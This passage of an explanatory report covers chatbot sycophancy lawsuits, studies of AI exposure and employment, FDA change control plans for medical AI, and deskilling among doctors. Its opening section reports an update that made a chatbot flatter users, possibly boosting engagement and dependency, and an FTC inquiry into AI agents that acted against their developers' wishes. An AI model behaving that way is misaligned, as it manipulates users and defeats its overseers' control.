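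State governments have also sued OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits. Florida had filed a similar one in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the main accusation as that OpenAI made false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

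No court has accepted that account of the company's motives, and the evidence is mixed. Lambert thinks the April update was a training error and that people attribute it to malice too readily. He spoke to staff who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies, and they were not thinking about user retention at all. But retention was one of the measures on which HH beat the other candidates. Both can be true, because choosing among versions by their A/B results can lead to manipulation that nobody intended, as in the cookery example.

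In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". The inquiry extends well beyond flattery to AI agents that acted against their developers' wishes. But internal documents like these could settle points that outsiders can't check, such as how clearly the testers warned about HH.

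### Releasing first and correcting later

Supporters of early release can point to the speed of the correction. OpenAI noticed the flattery within three days and removed the update within five. It also published an account that other companies can learn from, which Willison compared to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI argued that its evaluations will never catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. The tone of a chatbot also seems to fit Collingridge's advice, since its faults are quick to notice and easy to correct.

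Even for tone, the argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI did not need hundreds of millions of users to discover that HH was sycophantic. Its own testers had noticed that something was wrong, and it could have tested for sycophancy. Neither of Collingridge's conditions held for the effects of long conversations. These came to light slowly, and improving the model did not undo the harm to the people affected.

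Those people had not agreed to take part in a test, either. Participants in the MIT trial gave informed consent and received $100. Phang and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT users should also be told about any experiment on emotional well-being and choose whether to join. OpenAI did not regard the trial of HH as such an experiment, but it gave a random group of users a version that encouraged them more and brought them back more often.

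A better argument for learning from a large number of users is that some harms are too rare to show up in a small test. Suppose a new version doubles the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which the October estimate put at 0.07%. In an A/B test with 10,000 people per group, about 7 people would show signs with the old version and 14 with the new one, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 per group, the numbers would be about 70 and 140, which chance could hardly explain. A company could therefore detect such an effect before releasing an update to everyone if the test were large enough and it counted these signs, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI was counting thumbs-ups and return visits.

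## Forecasts about jobs compared with records of chatbot use

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, a team of researchers forecast which American jobs language models could affect. They had almost no data on use, so they based the forecast on what the models could do. Chatbot companies have since recorded what people ask for, and economists have looked for effects in payroll and tax records. People mostly use chatbots for the kinds of task the researchers expected, but they do many suitable tasks without them. The effect on employment is much less clear. In the United States, employment of young workers has declined in the most exposed occupations. Denmark has seen a similar decline, but it was no steeper at employers that had adopted chatbots.

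### How an exposure score works

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used O*NET, an American government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. A task was rated E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if extra software built on the model would be needed, and E0 if neither would be enough. People who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated the tasks, and GPT-4 rated them separately.

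An occupation's exposure score adds up the ratings of its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. It has three versions:

α = share rated E1

β = share rated E1 + 0.5 × share rated E2

ζ = share rated E1 + share rated E2

The half weight in β allows for the investment that extra software requires. Suppose that the database listed six tasks for a letting agent, who finds tenants for landlords:

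| Task | Kind | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write descriptions of flats | Core | 20% | E1 |
| Check applicants' documents | Core | 20% | E2 |
| Show flats to visitors | Core | 20% | E0 |
| Inspect flats for damage | Core | 20% | E0 |
| Translate messages from tenants | Supplementary | 10% | E1 |
| Hand over keys | Supplementary | 10% | E0 |

Here α is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and ζ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

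By the β measure, 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where more than half were. Better-paid jobs generally scored higher. The ratings were rough, since GPT-4 and the human raters agreed only 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the measure. Few of the human raters had done the jobs they rated, and they had in mind the models of early 2023, which could do much less than current ones.

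### Why exposure does not predict job loss

Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between tools that help a worker and tools that replace one, and they did not forecast how quickly employers would adopt either.

Suppose the letting agent spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on the two E1 tasks, and a chatbot halves that time. The same work then takes 34 hours, so an agency with 20 agents could manage with 17. But if the agency lowers its fees and attracts 18% more business, it needs all 20 again, and with 30% more business it needs 22. If landlords start writing their own advertisements with a chatbot and stop using agencies, the agency may need far fewer than 17. The exposure score is 0.4 however many agents the agency ends up needing.

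Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, describe a prominent earlier attempt to measure which American jobs companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later employment in most of them was still growing at a healthy rate.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Chatbot companies hold much better evidence of use, but the conversations are private and far too numerous for people to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has its own chatbot, Claude, do the reading. Suppose that a teacher pastes in an angry email from a parent and asks for a polite reply. Clio processes the conversation in five steps:

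1. **Extracting features.** A model notes the language, the topic and the task, with instructions to leave out private details. The teacher's request becomes "draft a reply to a parent's complaint".
2. **Clustering.** Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places a set number of centre points among them, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
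3. **Dropping small groups.** Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. **Summarising.** A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, such as "Write messages to pupils' parents", again without private details.
5. **Auditing.** A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Clio then sorts the rest into broader categories for analysts to browse.

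Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they ran it on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the groups that analysts could see. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the 94% figure may be too high. One clean audit doesn't guarantee privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues say they can't offer a mathematical guarantee because the summaries are free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries, and gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the audit, and authorised staff can trace the results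 to individual accounts.

The privacy measures limit what researchers can learn. Removing small groups also removes rare uses, and Clio analyzes only the conversation, so researchers can't tell whether the teacher sent the reply.

Claude is a deep learning model like ChatGPT, but Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not train Claude on users' conversations by default. Anthropic often replaces Claude with a newer version, and people then find new uses for it, so records of its use can change even if the jobs haven't.

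### What people ask for

Anthropic publishes many of its findings in the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches each conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost half at weekends. Conversations most often produce explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). How much people delegate depends heavily on which version of Claude they use. Someone writing a blog post in the ordinary chat typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times, but in Claude Code, which can work alone for hours, the typical user gives a single instruction.

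Chatterji, Deming and other economists at OpenAI and Harvard studied ChatGPT use in 2025. National Review reports that 4.2% of messages concerned programming, while *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) puts computing and mathematical tasks at 32% of Claude's consumer conversations. Writing accounted for 40% of ChatGPT's work messages, and in about two thirds of writing messages, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate existing text. According to Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, people sought advice or explanations in about half of all use and asked ChatGPT to complete a task in 40%.

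Harvard University (2025) reports that recording information and making decisions were among the top uses of ChatGPT in nearly every occupation. Even teachers used it more for recording information than for teaching. Exposure scores treat each occupation as a separate set of tasks, so they can miss how much chatbots help with the paperwork that most office jobs share.

Many people also use chatbots for work that people in other occupations used to do. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (July 2026) reported on more than 800,000 messages from American users. According to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, the company took users' occupations from their business accounts and had ChatGPT classify each message as a generic task, one from the user's own occupation or one from another occupation. Tasks from other occupations made up 16.8% of work messages and 43.5% of occupation-specific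 messages. These figures imply that about 61% of work messages were generic and 22% were specific to the user's own occupation.

Any index that matches conversations to jobs can attribute chatbot use to the wrong occupation. If a salesperson asks a chatbot to explore customer data that an analyst would once have handled, the index counts it as use in the analyst's occupation. The analyst may never have opened a chatbot and may have less work as a result of the salesperson's use.

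### How the forecast compares with use

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the 2023 ratings with four editions of the Economic Index. They found that 97% of the tasks people brought to Claude were rated E1 or E2, compared with only about half of all tasks in the database. The forecast therefore did far better than chance at predicting what people would use a chatbot for.

The 2023 ratings of which tasks language models could speed up were a much poorer guide to how many of those tasks people would use them for. By those ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, but recorded use of Claude covered only 33% of it. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was zero for 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards. Legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can all hold back use. For instance, Eloundou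 and colleagues gave authorising drug refills the highest exposure rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw anyone use Claude for it.

Part of the gap comes from how coverage is calculated. A task counts in full if Claude does it alone, but only half if a person works alongside it. If programmers and mathematicians used Claude for every suitable task but always stayed involved, coverage would be about 47%, not 94%. Work done with other chatbots doesn't count. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 of its users for the June report, and their estimates of the share of their work that AI could do on its own were higher than the coverage measured for their occupations. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

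Massenkoff and McCrory also checked their measure against the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of additional coverage, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower, while the 2023 scores alone were not linked to projected growth. This is weak support, because the projections are themselves forecasts. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves say that such projections have added little to what extending past trends would predict.

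### More code, but few more releases

Heavy use doesn't necessarily lead to a similar increase in finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using records of when each developer used AI tools, they compared those who took up a tool with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

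The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

They attribute the difference to work that still depends on people. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25 for AI and human effort. A value that low means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In a simple formula with this elasticity and equal weights,

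output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs start at 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and human work stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, it would never exceed 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows how a company's records of AI-written code could grow enormously while its need for people barely changed.

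*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck inside one company. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Over the same period, the share of Anthropic's technical job openings that were junior fell. A single AI developer is hardly typical, and its hiring may have changed for other reasons, but a similar pattern appears in much broader data.

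### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their β scores.

They found that employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other three groups rather than lost jobs.

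The shortfall has widened since July 2025, when it was 15% by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, using a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm. The shortfall came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. One possible reason is that AI replaces the textbook knowledge beginners bring, but not what people learn on the job.

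Critics have suggested that rising interest rates hit the same occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (February 2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment generally but poorly explain a fall concentrated among beginners. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs.

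Other objections come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own analysis. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which over-represent large firms. It also shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. This last result is hard to interpret. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

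Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, using data from a government survey. But people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in those occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures by occupation can miss young people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to report.

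### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

ADP's records show whom a firm employs but not whether it uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses both kinds of information for Denmark. In late 2024, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered a survey about chatbots that Humlum and Vestergaard ran with the national statistics office. The respondents worked in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The office could match every answer to official records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

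They then compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared since ChatGPT's launch, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that users' average monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner, and that of similar non-users rose from 37,000 to 39,000. A company with data only on its users would record a pay rise of 5%. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of zero, because both gained 2,000 kroner.

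The estimated effects were also close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects above 2% on earnings or hours, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity. FlowingData (2025) reported a limit of 1% from the first version of the study, so the revised estimates are less precise but still show no effect.

The content of work had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. These tasks included checking the chatbots' output and writing rules for their use. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who changed than for other workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

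Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But the trend did not differ between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the American figures, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring beginners.

Finding no difference between workplaces with and without chatbots doesn't rule out that AI reduced hiring in some other way. For example, if young programmers' employment falls from 100 to 89 at both kinds of workplace while employment in less exposed occupations grows from 100 to 110, comparing occupations gives a shortfall of 19%. Comparing workplaces gives no effect, but as in the feed experiments, this comparison misses any effect that reaches both groups. AI could still be responsible if customers now use chatbots instead of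 hiring either kind of firm, or if all employers are holding back because they expect better AI soon, but something unrelated to AI could also produce the same numbers.

The comparison was also imperfect because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. The Danish data end in December 2024, three months before Claude Code launched, and the American shortfall has widened since then. Repeating the Danish analysis with data from 2025 and 2026 would show whether adopters have begun to differ from non-adopters.

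### People missing from the logs

A chatbot company could not have done either study with its own records. Suppose a publisher starts translating its catalogue with Claude and stops commissioning ten freelance translators. Anthropic's logs would show a new user with many translation tasks. The freelancers would appear in the logs only if they also used Claude, and even then the logs would not show that they had lost income.

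The logs also over-represent certain occupations. Yin and Ogut measure this by dividing an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment:

representation = share of conversations / share of employment

Computing and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of American employment but 32% of Claude's consumer conversations, so their representation (share of conversations divided by share of employment) is about 9.4. Food preparation jobs make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations, so their representation is 0.08. Collecting more conversations from the same users makes these shares more precise but no more representative.

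Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between AI exposure and employment in census data from 2015 to 2024, changing only the source of the usage data. Claude's consumer and business records gave effects in opposite directions. When they reweighted the usage data to match the occupations of the whole workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93% with Claude data, becoming indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% with data from Microsoft's Copilot. The link that Massenkoff and McCrory had found between AI exposure and official job projections shrank by 45%.

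This criticism doesn't affect the 19% shortfall, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated from the 2023 ratings, not from logs. It does bear on their finding that young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, because they relied on the Economic Index for that distinction.

Reweighting requires only published employment figures, but it can't correct for differences between chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation. Programmers who use Claude, for example, may do different work from those who don't. Linking individual usage records to official statistics would address this by letting researchers follow both groups and see who changed jobs, lost hours or stopped working. If researchers also knew which employers and customers had adopted chatbots, they could look for losses among people like the freelance translators.

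So far, studies have only partly linked chatbot use to other information about workers. Humlum and Vestergaard have data on people's pay but rely on workers' memories of their chatbot use. Anthropic linked its June survey to actual usage, but only for its own customers, of whom 12% were women and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users but received only aggregate data, which protects privacy but can't be matched to an individual's tax record. A full link would require a trusted body, such as a statistics office, to hold identifiable usage records long enough to match them.

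## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic can replace a chatbot model at any time. In the United States, a company that makes diagnostic software usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and traditionally needed permission again for each significant change. The FDA now lets companies submit a plan for future updates with the product. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can release those updates without asking again.

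The plan governs how the software changes. Doctors also change how they examine and treat patients once they have the software, and researchers have begun to study the effects of these changes.

### Locked and adaptive software

A locked model gives the same answer to the same scan until the manufacturer installs a new version. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, traditional approval assumes that a device does not change after the regulator examines it.

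A model that keeps learning violates that assumption. If a program for reading X-rays adjusted itself every time a radiologist corrected it, after a year two hospitals could be using two different programs, neither of which the FDA had tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* calls this divergence from the reviewed version a safety concern. But a locked model can also get worse, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients.

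As a compromise, the FDA allows predetermined change control plans, under which a manufacturer can replace one locked version of its software with another by following rules the FDA has already reviewed. The system is adaptive if the new training data come from hospitals that use the software. The FDA first proposed a framework for such changes in a 2019 discussion paper, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The FDA published guidance on the plans in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025.

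### What a plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a company might sell a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and want to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. Its plan could contain the following:

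| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Up to twice a year, the company retrains the model on scans from new hospitals. The model still looks only for collapsed lungs, and only in adults. |
| Protocol | Three radiologists label every new scan. The company tests the model on patients whose scans it did not use for training. It releases the new version only if that version finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the authorised one, both overall and on each type of scanner. |
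| Impact assessment | The model should miss fewer cases on unfamiliar scanners. It might miss more at the original hospitals, so the test includes their scans too. |

Suppose the test contains 200 collapsed lungs, 150 on scans from fixed machines and 50 on scans from portable ones. The authorised version finds 175 of them (135 fixed and 40 portable), and the retrained version finds 180 (144 fixed and 36 portable). The retrained version finds more overall, perhaps because the new hospitals mostly sent scans from fixed machines, but the company can't release it under this plan because it misses more cases on portable ones.

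Any deviation from the plan, or any change outside its scope, still requires a new submission to the FDA, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). In the example, the company would need a new submission if it used two radiologists instead of three, or if it wanted the model to detect pneumonia as well.

### An update to a lung scan model

Fibresolve, a deep learning model that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this process. The first version used only CT scans. The second adds another neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The research team includes staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

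Of the 83 patients with the disease, the new version identified 37 and the old one 34. Of the 217 without it, the new version correctly cleared 191 and the old one 188. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was not worse by more than 10 percentage points, and results that met the targets set for the original. The share of cases identified rose by 3.6 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to +9.1, so the update passed.

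Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the update with the originally authorised version, which prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates. If each update only had to come within this margin of the previous version, five updates that each lost 3 points would leave the model 15 points worse than the one the FDA had examined.

The test used patients from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018, so the results don't show how the model performs on the scanners and patients of 2026. They also don't show what doctors do with the model's answers. The software changed after its release, but it didn't learn from its own use, because the company trained the new network on the same group of patients as the first version.

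### How many companies use the plans

Few devices have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. A later research letter, covered in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), also found that most manufacturers don't use the plans and called this a "missed opportunity". The FDA authorised AI devices 1,614 times between 1995 and June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

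Outsiders often can't tell what kinds of patients a manufacturer tested its model on. Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, only 26 reported the patients' race or ethnicity, and only 73 reported their sex. A hospital that receives an update may therefore find it hard to judge whether the test patients resembled its own.

The FDA also acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that tests before release are not enough. It wrote that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked hospitals, companies and the public how they measure performance in real use, where they get the data, what prompts them to look more closely and how they respond when performance declines. The request proposed no new rules, and comments were due by 1 December 2025.

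### A harmful prediction that becomes more accurate

Monitoring of this kind usually checks whether a model's predictions still match what happens to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can pass this check while harming patients. It covers models whose predictions of patients' outcomes influence who gets treatment, a medical case of performative prediction.

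In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

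Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours still survive that long, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours do.

A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When a model makes only two different predictions, the formula is

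AUC = (share of survivors with the higher prediction + share of deaths with the lower prediction) / 2

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors with the higher prediction | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Deaths with the lower prediction | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
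| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's score goes up.

By contrast, a useful model's AUC can fall when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors use the model to identify the high-risk patients and treat them, which halves their heart attacks to 15. The two groups' heart attack rates are now closer, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew models when their AUC fell would withdraw this one and keep the harmful cancer model.

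A calibration check, which compares predicted and actual rates, would at first reveal the cancer model's error, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than the AUC. The usual remedy, retraining the model on the new patients, could also hide the problem. The retrained model will predict 20% survival for this group, which matches the records, and the hospital will have even less reason to treat them. Such an update could satisfy a change control plan that required testing on recent patients.

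The proof covers a deliberately simple case, in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, although doctors do use scores to spare patients with small cell lung cancer a treatment that seems futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a hospital denies artificial lungs to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The machines later improve, but nobody notices that they could now help these patients, because none of the patients receives one.

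Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's earlier principles for these plans because the principles focus monitoring mostly on predictive performance. They would rather monitor who gets treated and how patients fare. They think the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or care teams.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In the radiotherapy example, doctors change a treatment because of what the software predicts. They might also lose some of their ability to do the software's task themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible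 growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, it was switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

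| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The share without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they used AI.

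If that is right, it affects how to read trials of the software. Someone who looked only at the period after AI was introduced would conclude that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with AI was still lower than before its introduction, though that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues think part of this benefit may come from doctors in the trials doing worse than usual on the examinations without AI. The feed experiments had a similar weakness, because the algorithm could also affect people in the comparison group.

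### Objections to the Polish result

The clinics also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer growths. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

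The results of examinations with AI give this objection some support. If AI helps as much as the trials found, and the only problem was that doctors had become worse without it, detection with AI should have risen above 28.4%. It was 25.3%, as one might expect if a heavier workload or a different mix of patients had lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying. The reason for the examination was also missing for 37% of patients.

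Chance may have contributed too. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as would happen if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not clearly change. In a reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

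In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
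|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after using AI than before. The two studies may not conflict, however, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would fit Osmani's idea of a change in habits.

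The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss. Some of them also performed few examinations in that phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, still found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

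### A mammography trial with clear benefits

The best evidence that AI can help doctors find cancer comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, 2026).

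This is much stronger evidence than the Polish study offers, because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. But the trial measured outcomes for the women and was not designed to track the radiologists' skills. To measure those, researchers would have to test the same radiologists without AI before they started using it and again some years later, preferably alongside others who had never used it. If the same radiologists read images for both groups of women, a loss of unaided skill would have made AI look better by comparison, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened in the colonoscopy trials. The lower workload is useful where radiologists are scarce, but it may give them less practice.

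Some loss of skill might be acceptable if doctors find more cancers. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool can give more attention to the rest, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They consider this reliance unsafe when hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need if the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

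### The device and the people who use it

A change control plan covers neither of these measures. The maker of a polyp detector could follow its plan perfectly, and each new version could find more growths in stored videos than the last, while doctors might find fewer when they work without it. The manufacturer wouldn't learn of this from the detector, which records nothing when it is switched off.

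The FDA's request for comment also focused on the device. The agency asked how doctors' use of a device affects the device's performance over time, but not how using the device affects the way doctors perform when they work without it. The FDA regulates the companies that make devices, while hospitals and professional bodies train doctors and check their work. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, for example, has published a curriculum for using AI safely.

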